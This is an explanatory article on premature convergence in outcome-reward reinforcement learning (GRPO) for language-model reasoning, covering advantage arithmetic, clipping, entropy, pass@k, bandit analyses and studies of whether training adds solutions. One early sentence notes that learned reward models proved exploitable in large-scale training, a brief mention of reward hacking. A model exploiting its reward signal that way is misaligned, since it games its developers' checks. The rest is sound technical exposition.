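# Premature convergence in outcome-reward reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, and the exploration methods proposed against it

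## How a model is trained from final answers alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training large language models to reason. A developer takes a model that can already produce text, gives it problems whose answers a program can check, samples several solutions to each, and adjusts the model so that solutions ending in a correct answer become more likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions or grade the steps. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests. Developers usually make the adjustment with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO).

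With this kind of training, accuracy tends to rise quickly and then level off, while the model's attempts at a given problem grow more alike. The plateau counts as premature convergence if a different algorithm could have taken the same model further on the same data. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to the limits of the base model, some to the loss of randomness in its output, some to undirected exploration, and some to the training objective. Each explanation has its own remedies, nearly all of which change some part of the GRPO procedure.

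*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the company DeepSeek on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced GRPO. The standard algorithm before it, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward a half-finished response will earn. That network takes up memory and is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a score. GRPO drops it and compares each response with others to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model to score responses. GRPO became widely adopted a year later with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which replaced the learned reward model with fixed rules because such models had proved exploitable in large-scale training. During this phase of training, which used no human-written solutions, the paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an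 American competition for strong secondary-school students. By July 2026, Bay and Yearick (2026) were calling GRPO the "workhorse" of the field in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

### One problem, eight attempts

Take a problem: how many positive integers below 1000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? The answer is 400.

The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so running the same prompt twice usually produces different text. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled during training. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for each problem. DeepSeekMath used 64 and DeepSeek-R1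 used 16. Eight is also common and keeps the arithmetic short.

Suppose one of the eight rollouts ends in 400. Some of the others end in 466, having subtracted the multiples of 15 once instead of twice, and the rest in 532, having forgotten to subtract them at all. The checker gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0. This is an *outcome reward*: it depends only on the final answer. A rollout with two errors that happen to cancel would also get 1, and a sound argument with a slip in the last subtraction would get 0. (Practice is a little less pure than the definition. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also received a reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required tags.)

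GRPO then turns the eight rewards into *advantages*, the numbers that set how strongly the update reinforces or discourages each rollout. For rollout i with reward rᵢ,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. With one success in eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. Other counts give other values:

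| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(These figures use the standard deviation that divides by 8. Software that divides by 7 gives slightly smaller advantages, +2.47 and −0.35 in the first case.)

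If k of the G rollouts in a group are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(k/(G−k)). The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so in a group of eight, a lone success or a lone failure gets seven times the weight of each other rollout. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so systems that give −1 for a wrong answer produce the same advantages as systems that give 0.

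When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, as *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) does in its statement of the algorithm. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the policy's reward signal at that step. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts in a group receive the same reward with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For G = 8, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Such groups are common in real data. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64.

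Where there is a signal, it is coarse, because every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. In the rollout that reached 400, the decisive step (subtracting the multiples of 15 twice) receives the same advantage, +2.65, as the opening pleasantry and any abandoned detour. In a rollout that ended in 466, the update makes nine correct lines less likely along with the faulty tenth. Only averaging over many groups separates the useful tokens from the rest, because the updates to tokens that appear equally often in right and wrong rollouts roughly cancel. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, which worked better than scoring outcomes in its experiments but requires a second model to judge the steps. Most later work has scored only outcomes.

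### The clipped objective

The advantages enter an objective that the training program maximises by adjusting the model's parameters θ. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* gave it,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right]$$

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)$$

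$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The question is q, the i-th rollout is oᵢ, and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens. The expectation is over questions and the groups of rollouts sampled for them. Sᵢ averages over the tokens t of the i-th rollout, and J averages the Sᵢ over the group.

The ratio ρ is the probability the current policy gives a token divided by the probability the policy gave it when sampling the rollout. It starts at 1. Raising ρ increases the objective if the advantage is positive and decreases it if the advantage is negative. Without the objective's other terms, the update would therefore keep making tokens from good rollouts more likely and tokens from bad rollouts less likely for as long as it reused the same batch.

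*Clipping* limits this. If ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 at sampling time, the objective for a correct rollout rewards increases up to 0.60 and is flat beyond that. For a wrong rollout, it rewards decreases down to 0.40 and is flat below that. The limit is one-sided because the formula takes a minimum. If updates on other text have lowered the token's probability to 0.30 although its advantage is positive, the unclipped term applies and the update still pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past its bound, but the probability can still pass it, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update aimed at one can also change another.

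How much clipping matters depends on how many updates the program makes from one batch of rollouts. DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch, so ρ was 1 at every gradient computation and clipping had no effect. Clipping takes effect when the program splits a large batch into pieces and updates on them in turn, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training did with 8,192 rollouts in 16 pieces. The clipping setting ε is usually 0.2, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports ε = 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of its main model, which allows an elevenfold increase and sets no effective limit on a decrease. According to the paper, a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one risks instability.

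The last term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the *base model*, which is the model before this round of reinforcement learning. The program estimates the divergence for each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If a token's probability has risen from 0.25 under the reference to 0.50 now, the estimate is 0.19, which is then multiplied by the coefficient β. β was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, which also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

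Many later systems omit the penalty by setting β to zero. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text a learned reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are reliable. A rule that compares final answers doesn't depend on this similarity, so omitting the penalty is defensible. Omitting it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use.

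Much of the later research uses two variants of GRPO as baselines. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), introduced by Liu and colleagues, omits the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Omitting the latter changes how much weight easy and hard problems receive. DAPO, from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect with new groups until the batch is full (dynamic sampling). It also raises only the upper clipping bound, from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more.

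### Entropy and pass@k

Claims about stalled training rest mostly on two measurements, one of how spread out the policy is and one of what it can solve.

*Policy entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. At a single step, it is the negative sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability times its logarithm. If four tokens have probability 0.25 each, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. If one has 0.97 and three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. If one token is certain, it is zero. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the usual definition for a whole policy, which averages this quantity over the tokens of a response, then over responses and prompts. A ten-token response with four equally likely options at one step and only one possible token at each of the other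 nine has an average entropy of 0.14.

Researchers call a rapid fall in policy entropy to near zero during training *entropy collapse*, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes it as a frequent problem. Entropy measures variation in the choice of words, so it is at best an indirect measure of how many *solution strategies* a policy has. In what follows, a solution strategy means a distinct way of solving a problem, as opposed to a different wording of the same way. A policy that always applies inclusion–exclusion to the divisibility problem, but phrases it a hundred ways, can have higher entropy than one that switches between two methods and words each the same way every time.

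*Pass@k* measures what the policy can solve: it is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that k of the n samples, picked at random, are all wrong. If two of eight rollouts are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The more obvious calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ = 0.68, is too low on average.

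With k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds, it shows which problems the model can solve at all. *Coverage* is the average pass@k at large k, or the share of a set of problems that a model can solve within many samples. Varied samples help more at large k than at k = 1. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

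Yue, Chen and colleagues made coverage a central measure in this debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They point out that in mathematics a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and that this risk grows with k. At an astronomically large k, even randomly sampled tokens would contain a solution. They therefore kept k to practical sizes, such as 128 or 1,024, and read a sample of the successful solutions by hand.

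### Three things that look like a plateau

Every successful training run ends in ordinary convergence, which is not a fault. As the model learns to solve more problems, more groups are entirely correct. Those groups give no signal, so the updates shrink. Entropy also falls, because the model puts less probability on wrong solutions to problems it has learned to solve.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, distinguish this natural convergence from convergence that the algorithm induces. They define *premature convergence* as a plateau below what another algorithm could reach with the same model and data. A flat curve alone therefore cannot establish it; another algorithm has to be run and get further. They cite a scaling study in which two algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, had higher estimated final performance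 than DAPO. *DAPO* (2025) provides a looser example, in which plain GRPO took the base model Qwen2.5-32B to 30% on AIME 2024 and the full DAPO recipe took it to 50%. The recipe also changed how the program treated very long responses and weighted tokens, so the gap shows that the algorithm mattered, but not that a lack of variety held the GRPO run back.

A policy can also lose diversity without losing accuracy. The divisibility problem has at least two good solutions. One uses inclusion–exclusion, adding the 333 multiples of 3 to the 199 multiples of 5 and subtracting twice the 66 multiples of 15. The other uses the fact that every block of 15 consecutive integers contains six that qualify, so it multiplies six by the 66 full blocks and adds the four qualifying integers left over. A policy that used each method half the time could lose the second entirely and still answer 400 every time.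 Any harm would appear on another problem where block counting was the only method likely to work.

Accuracy can even rise while coverage falls. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 above 0.99. If after training it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its pass@1 rises to 0.6 and its pass@8 falls to 0.6. Yue and colleagues report that pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell in real training.

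Papers often conflate the three and use "entropy collapse" for all of them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is more cautious than most and says only that collapse may cause premature convergence. Jia and colleagues avoid the term altogether. They argue that entropy describes how concentrated a policy is and does not show whether its responses are correct or its variety useful. Avoiding the term seems the better practice, at least until there is evidence that the fall in entropy causes the damage.

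### What exploration means here

In most of reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown, such as walking down an untried corridor in a maze. When a language model solves a maths problem, the result of each action is known in advance. In Liu and colleagues' formal description, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the result is the same text with that token added. The only unknown is whether the final answer will be marked correct. Because GRPO learns only from responses that the policy itself produces, a new way of solving a problem can enter training only if the policy samples it.

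If the policy never samples a correct answer to a problem, it learns nothing from that problem. Liu and colleagues therefore measure a base model's ability to explore by its pass@8 before training, and by that measure all the base models they tested were ready for reinforcement learning.

Every sequence of tokens has some probability above zero, but the number of samples limits which ones training is likely to find. Suppose a correct solution to some problem has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training went through its questions about 1.6 times, so the chance of sampling that solution at least once during the run would be roughly 2.5%. This estimate assumes that the probability stays fixed. Because all problems share one set of parameters, a habit reinforced on other problems, such as testing a formula on small numbers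 first, can make the rare solution common before the model next sees that problem. Much of the dispute is about how far this process can carry a model beyond its starting point.

Exploration requires the model to sample an unusual solution, and it also requires the update to leave that method likely enough to be sampled again. The outcome reward does not favour the unusual method. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, and one of the seven counts in blocks of 15 while the other six use the familiar method, all seven get the same advantage of +0.38.

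## Why training can settle on one way of solving a problem

It is easiest to see how a policy loses a method if we ignore the text and treat a problem as a single choice among a few solution strategies. Strategy i has a success rate sᵢ, the chance that a response using it ends in the right answer, and the policy picks it with probability pᵢ. Each strategy also has an adjustable number θᵢ, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σⱼ e^θⱼ. A one-step choice like this is called a *bandit*, after the slot machine, and its options are called arms. Researchers who disagree about what causes plateaus agree on the arithmetic of this model.

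### A better strategy can stay rare

The policy's accuracy J is the sum of pⱼsⱼ over all strategies. A small increase in θᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on accuracy gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(s_i - \bar{s}), \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_j p_j s_j$$

A training step of size η changes each logit by η times this amount on average. The bracket correctly raises the logits of strategies that score above the average s̄ and lowers the rest. The problem is the factor pᵢ, which scales each strategy's update by how often the policy already uses it.

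Suppose strategy A succeeds 60% of the time and the policy picks it 99% of the time, while strategy B succeeds 95% of the time and is picked 1% of the time. The average success rate is 0.6035. On an average update, B's logit rises by η × 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.6035) ≈ 0.0035η, and A's falls by the same amount. If the policy used each strategy half the time, the logits would move about 25 times as fast. With η = 1 and average updates, B would take about 155 updates to go from 1% to 50%, and nearly half of those would be needed to reach 2%. Starting from 0.1% would take more than nine times as long.

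In practice, each training update is computed from a small sample of rollouts, so it can differ from the average update. If each rollout has a 1% chance of using B, a group of eight contains B with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, and about twelve groups in thirteen provide no information about it. How the updates from those groups change B's probability depends on the algorithm.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, draws one response at a time and makes it more likely if it earned a reward. When the policy draws A and succeeds, which happens on 59% of draws, B's log-odds (its logit minus A's) fall by 0.02η. When it draws B and succeeds, which happens on about 1% of draws, they rise by 1.98η. These changes average out to the small gain computed above, but they consist of many small decreases and an occasional large increase. With η = 1, one successful draw of B raises its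 probability from 1% to about 7%. There is roughly an even chance that the policy instead goes a hundred draws without B, which lowers B's probability to about 0.45%. It then takes more than twice as long, on average, to draw B again, and if training ends before that happens, the trained policy will almost never use B.

*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) uses the term *committal* behaviour for this tendency to concentrate on whatever came up first. It illustrates the behaviour on a three-armed bandit with the natural policy gradient, a variant whose steps don't shrink for rare arms. When the baseline (the number subtracted from each reward) was low, policies quickly settled on one arm, sometimes the wrong one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that if an algorithm raises an arm's logit by a constant amount each time it samples that arm, an inferior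 arm has a positive probability of permanently excluding the others. Plain softmax policy gradient commits more slowly. If it samples only one arm, the probability left for the others shrinks like 1/t after t draws, whereas with the faster algorithms it shrinks exponentially. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that baselines may help more by making updates less committal than by reducing their variance, which is the usual explanation.

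GRPO uses the group's mean reward as a baseline, which removes the small losses altogether in the two-strategy model. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a group containing only A leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. When B appears, usually as one rollout in eight, its average advantage is +0.75 if it succeeds and −1.13 if it fails. Since B succeeds 19 times in 20, only quite bad luck would remove it.

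This protection depends on treating A as a single option whose success rate never changes. In text, a correct use of A and a botched one are different responses, and the policy can learn to prefer the first. Suppose they have separate logits, with probabilities of 59.4% and 39.6%, and B has the remaining 1%. A group with five correct uses of A and three botched ones raises the first logit by 0.48η, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. With η = 1, B's probability still falls from 1% to 0.82%, because the three probabilities must sum to one and correct uses of A have become more likely. The exact gradient of accuracy also lowers B's probability at first, so the drop isn't only due to unlucky sampling. Training improves the execution of a familiar method faster than it switches to another. In this example, the same update raises A's success rate from 60% to 80%, which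 removes more than half of B's advantage.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update goes ahead without the rare method. If a rollout is correct with probability μ, and correct by the rare method with probability τ, a group of N has mixed rewards but no correct example of the rare method with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

In the example, this is 47% for groups of 2, 91% for groups of 8, 74% for groups of 32 and 9% for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include B, so the risk is highest at the sizes in common use. Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy over 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct options rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them. The same pattern might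 appear in language models, but the group sizes at which it occurred in the simulation depend on the starting distribution and don't transfer.

### Equally good strategies

A policy can settle on one strategy even when others are equally good. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse a bandit with K good arms, which always earn 1, and one bad arm, which always earns 0. Each arm has its own logit. They prove that under REINFORCE or GRPO, with no KL penalty and a small enough step size, the policy almost surely converges to choosing a single good arm. Which good arm that is depends on the starting probabilities and on chance.

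While some rollouts still fail, the update gives the largest boost to whichever successful strategy is already more common. Suppose 60% of correct solutions use the first strategy and 40% the second, and a group of eight rollouts contains one failure. Each of the seven correct rollouts has an advantage of +0.38. On average, 4.2 of them use the first strategy and 2.8 the second, so the first strategy's logit rises by 0.20η and the second's by 0.13η. The next group will probably contain more rollouts that use the first strategy.

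Once the policy stops failing, GRPO stops updating it, because every answer in every group is correct. REINFORCE keeps reinforcing whichever strategy is sampled, so the proportions drift at random. Each sample moves the log-odds up or down by η when the split is even, but the usual sample moves them by only 0.02η when the split is 99 to 1. The policy therefore spends little time near an even split and much more near the extremes, where the favoured strategy supplies nearly all the training data.

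The published proof doesn't fully support the theorem's wording. It shows that the expected odds in favour of the leading arm grow, and infers that the expected odds against it shrink, which doesn't follow. With two perfect strategies and no bad arm, the log-odds under REINFORCE move in bounded steps whose expected change is zero, so they never settle. The policy spends most of its time almost entirely on one strategy, but very occasionally switches to the other. In a training run of ordinary length, the difference hardly matters. For GRPO, the proof measures the random movement only in groups with mixed rewards, which become rare as the policy improves. On a problem that the policy nearly always solves, the drift can stall long before the policy settles on one strategy.

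Dang and colleagues also show that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, it keeps the good arms in their original proportions, so the penalty can preserve variety but not add any. However, there may be little variety to preserve. They sampled 100 solutions from the small model Gemma-2-2B for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found that supervised fine-tuning alone had already put most of the probability on a single line of reasoning.

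*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for a task with several steps. The model receives a start node and a target node in a directed graph and must write out a path between them. The reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. The analysis assumes that the logits for the next node depend only on the current node and the target.

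Without a KL penalty, a policy-gradient step in this setting is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the policy has just produced. Training reduces the probability of wrong moves on the training pairs to zero. After that, the logits of the valid moves stay constant on average, but the expected KL divergence between the policy and a uniform distribution over those moves never decreases. Random changes to the logits average out, but their effects on the log-probabilities don't, because softmax is nonlinear.

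Wang and colleagues tested this by training a one-layer transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a random 100-node graph. Training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, while the number of different correct paths among 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair. Accuracy on pairs the model had not trained on fell as the paths became less varied. With a KL penalty, the model kept more paths but solved fewer of the training pairs.

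The experiment is the clearest example of diversity falling after accuracy has stopped rising, but it only partly applies to GRPO. Wang and colleagues used no baseline, so their update keeps reinforcing correct paths when every path is correct, whereas GRPO assigns those paths an advantage of zero.

### Groups that teach nothing

Groups with identical rewards thus halt the drift between equally good strategies, but they also waste some of the rare appearances of a better one. If B succeeds alongside seven successful uses of A, it gains nothing. The loss is greatest on hard problems, where a new method would be most useful. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a problem the policy solves 5% of the time, groups of eight give about 54% of the average update that very large groups would give. Reaching 95% would take groups of 69 rollouts, compared with 11 for a problem it solves half the time.

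*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of signal *advantage collapse*. Its Advantage Collapse Rate is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation of practically zero. Across six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained using groups of eight, the average rate ranged from 28% for the largest to 45% for the smallest.

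These rates are higher than expected from how the problems were chosen. He and colleagues had picked 500 problems that one of the six models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 30–50% of the time. At those success rates, at most 6% of groups should be all wrong or all correct. When that model was trained, 40% were, with 24.8% all wrong and 15.2% all correct. Either the success rates moved towards the extremes during training, or the rates used to select the problems overstated how often the model would succeed under training conditions.

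The study's main result is that, across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the collapse rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. This correlation is weak evidence that collapse lowers accuracy, because the same three settings also affect accuracy in other ways. For instance, larger models tend to have fewer uniform groups and higher scores.

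A more informative experiment in the same paper adds invented reward values when calculating a uniform group's mean and standard deviation, so that all-wrong responses get a negative advantage and all-correct ones a positive advantage. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 58.6% with plain GRPO, 63.2% when the change applied only to all-wrong groups, 60.8% when it applied only to all-correct groups, and 67.2% with both. Uniform groups therefore seem to hold training back. How much is harder to judge, because plain GRPO unexpectedly lowered the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2% to 49.8%. The study also did not measure whether the change preserved any variety in methods. Reinforcing all-correct groups could well reduce that variety, because it restarts the drift that GRPO would otherwise have halted.

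### Rare successes that begin like failures

A new method usually fails more often than it succeeds at first, and its failures start with the same words as its successes. Suppose three of eight rollouts begin the divisibility problem by counting in blocks of 15. One reaches the right answer, and the other two make mistakes later on. Of the five that use inclusion–exclusion, four are correct. The successful block count has an advantage of +0.77, and the two failures have −1.29 each. All three advantages apply to the tokens of the shared opening and add up to −1.81. The update therefore makes the policy less likely to start counting in blocks, even though one of those rollouts was correct.

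Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove a general version of this. If training makes one update per batch and averages the loss over all tokens in the group, GRPO is equivalent to an algorithm that scores each shared prefix by the mean reward of the rollouts that begin with it. The size of the update for a prefix also grows with the number of rollouts that share it. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution to the loss by that number.

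One experiment isolated the effect by having GPT-2, a small language model, walk through a binary tree, choosing left or right four times. One randomly chosen path earned +1. Every other path that shared its first choice, or its first two in some runs, earned a penalty, and all remaining paths earned +0.7. The model trained for 250 steps with groups of 16, under six versions of these settings and with five random seeds for each. Over the last 50 training steps, GRPO produced the best path between 0% and 40% of the time, depending on the version, and λ-GRPO between 36% and 75%. The gap was widest with one shared choice and a penalty of −1, where GRPO produced the best path 0% of the time and λ-GRPO 75%. GRPO had sampled that path early in training but failed to retain it.

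Sullivan and Koller built the tree to bring out the problem. Its penalties make paths near the best one score far worse than the alternatives, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 creates a smaller gap. Moving away from a prefix that leads to these paths is also the correct short-term response, given how the policy currently performs. It is harmful because the policy gives up a method before learning to carry it out.

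When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with groups of six responses, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained shared prefixes. A single shared opening token counts as a prefix, so this figure doesn't show how often a prefix commits a response to a method. On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. The comparisons covered two models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, each with and without a KL penalty, and some used only 30 or 40 problems.

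### What the bandit models leave out

The calculations above follow a single problem through hundreds of updates, which rarely happens in isolation. A language model uses the same parameters for all problems, so it has no separate logit for counting in blocks of 15. In a run that visits each problem only once or twice, most of the change in how the model approaches a problem comes from updates on other problems.

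Sharing parameters across problems can make a rare method common by carrying over a habit learned on other problems, but it can also eliminate one. For example, inclusion–exclusion may earn rewards on thousands of counting problems until the policy starts every counting problem with it, including the few where it doesn't help. A theorem about independent arms doesn't determine which effect will be larger.

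Success rates also change as the model learns, and strategies are not clearly separated. A long response can try one method, abandon it and check the answer with another, so a policy that always begins the same way may still use several methods within a response.

There is little direct evidence about how training on one problem affects others. The closest comes from a maze task in Plyusov and colleagues' paper. Each maze has exactly one correct sequence of moves, so the drift among correct solutions that Dang and colleagues describe cannot occur within a maze. Pass@k could still fall during training, which suggests that learning some mazes made the solutions to others less likely.

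## The view that the base model sets the limit

If learning some problems can make the solutions to others less likely, a trained model may end up able to solve fewer problems than its base model. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every family of open models they tested. They drew the strong conclusion that outcome-reward training makes some of the base model's existing solutions more likely, loses others, and adds no new ones. The claims that training loses solutions and that it adds none need separate evidence, because a method might prevent the losses without adding any solutions.

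### Coverage before and after training

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by another project, SimpleRL-Zoo. That project used GRPO on GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also tested two models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. For programming, they used CodeR1-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 problems, and DeepCoder-14B. For problems that combine text and images, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves.

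Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. The same happened on the programming and visual tasks. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The base models also solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In one block of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

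To follow coverage during training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and set aside another 821 for testing:

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
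| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4. Much of the later training seems to have fitted the model to the training problems while reducing its coverage of others.

Early in training, reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 only slightly, if at all. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms on the same data, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. The resulting models' test pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored marginally above the base model's 69.1%. These runs are better evidence that training adds little than that it always lowers pass@256.

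### Whether the solutions were there already

A trained model might solve the same problems in new ways, so Yue and colleagues measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It equals 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the text becomes less likely. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each problem from each model. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means they were the kind of response the base model tends to write.

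Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is poorly suited to detecting a single unlikely step because it averages over all tokens. In a 1,000-token response, a decisive step whose first token has probability 0.001 instead of 1 raises perplexity by only about 0.7%. A solution could therefore depend on an idea the base model almost never produces and still have ordinary perplexity.

Direct sampling gives firmer evidence. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and its pass@4 was 60%. These are school-level problems, so the result shows little about hard ones.

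They also found that a short GRPO run on a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, mainly strengthened internal features linked to formatting, such as step breaks and answer delimiters. When they added those features to the untrained model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level reached with GRPO. Accuracy judged without regard to format changed much less, though it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when they continued training for another 2,000 steps. Results from short runs may therefore reflect changes in formatting more than changes in reasoning.

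A base model's successes at large k could also be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time but at least once. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning. On the hardest of the rest, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model to four out of six. Guessing is hardly an issue in programming, because a program has to pass every test.

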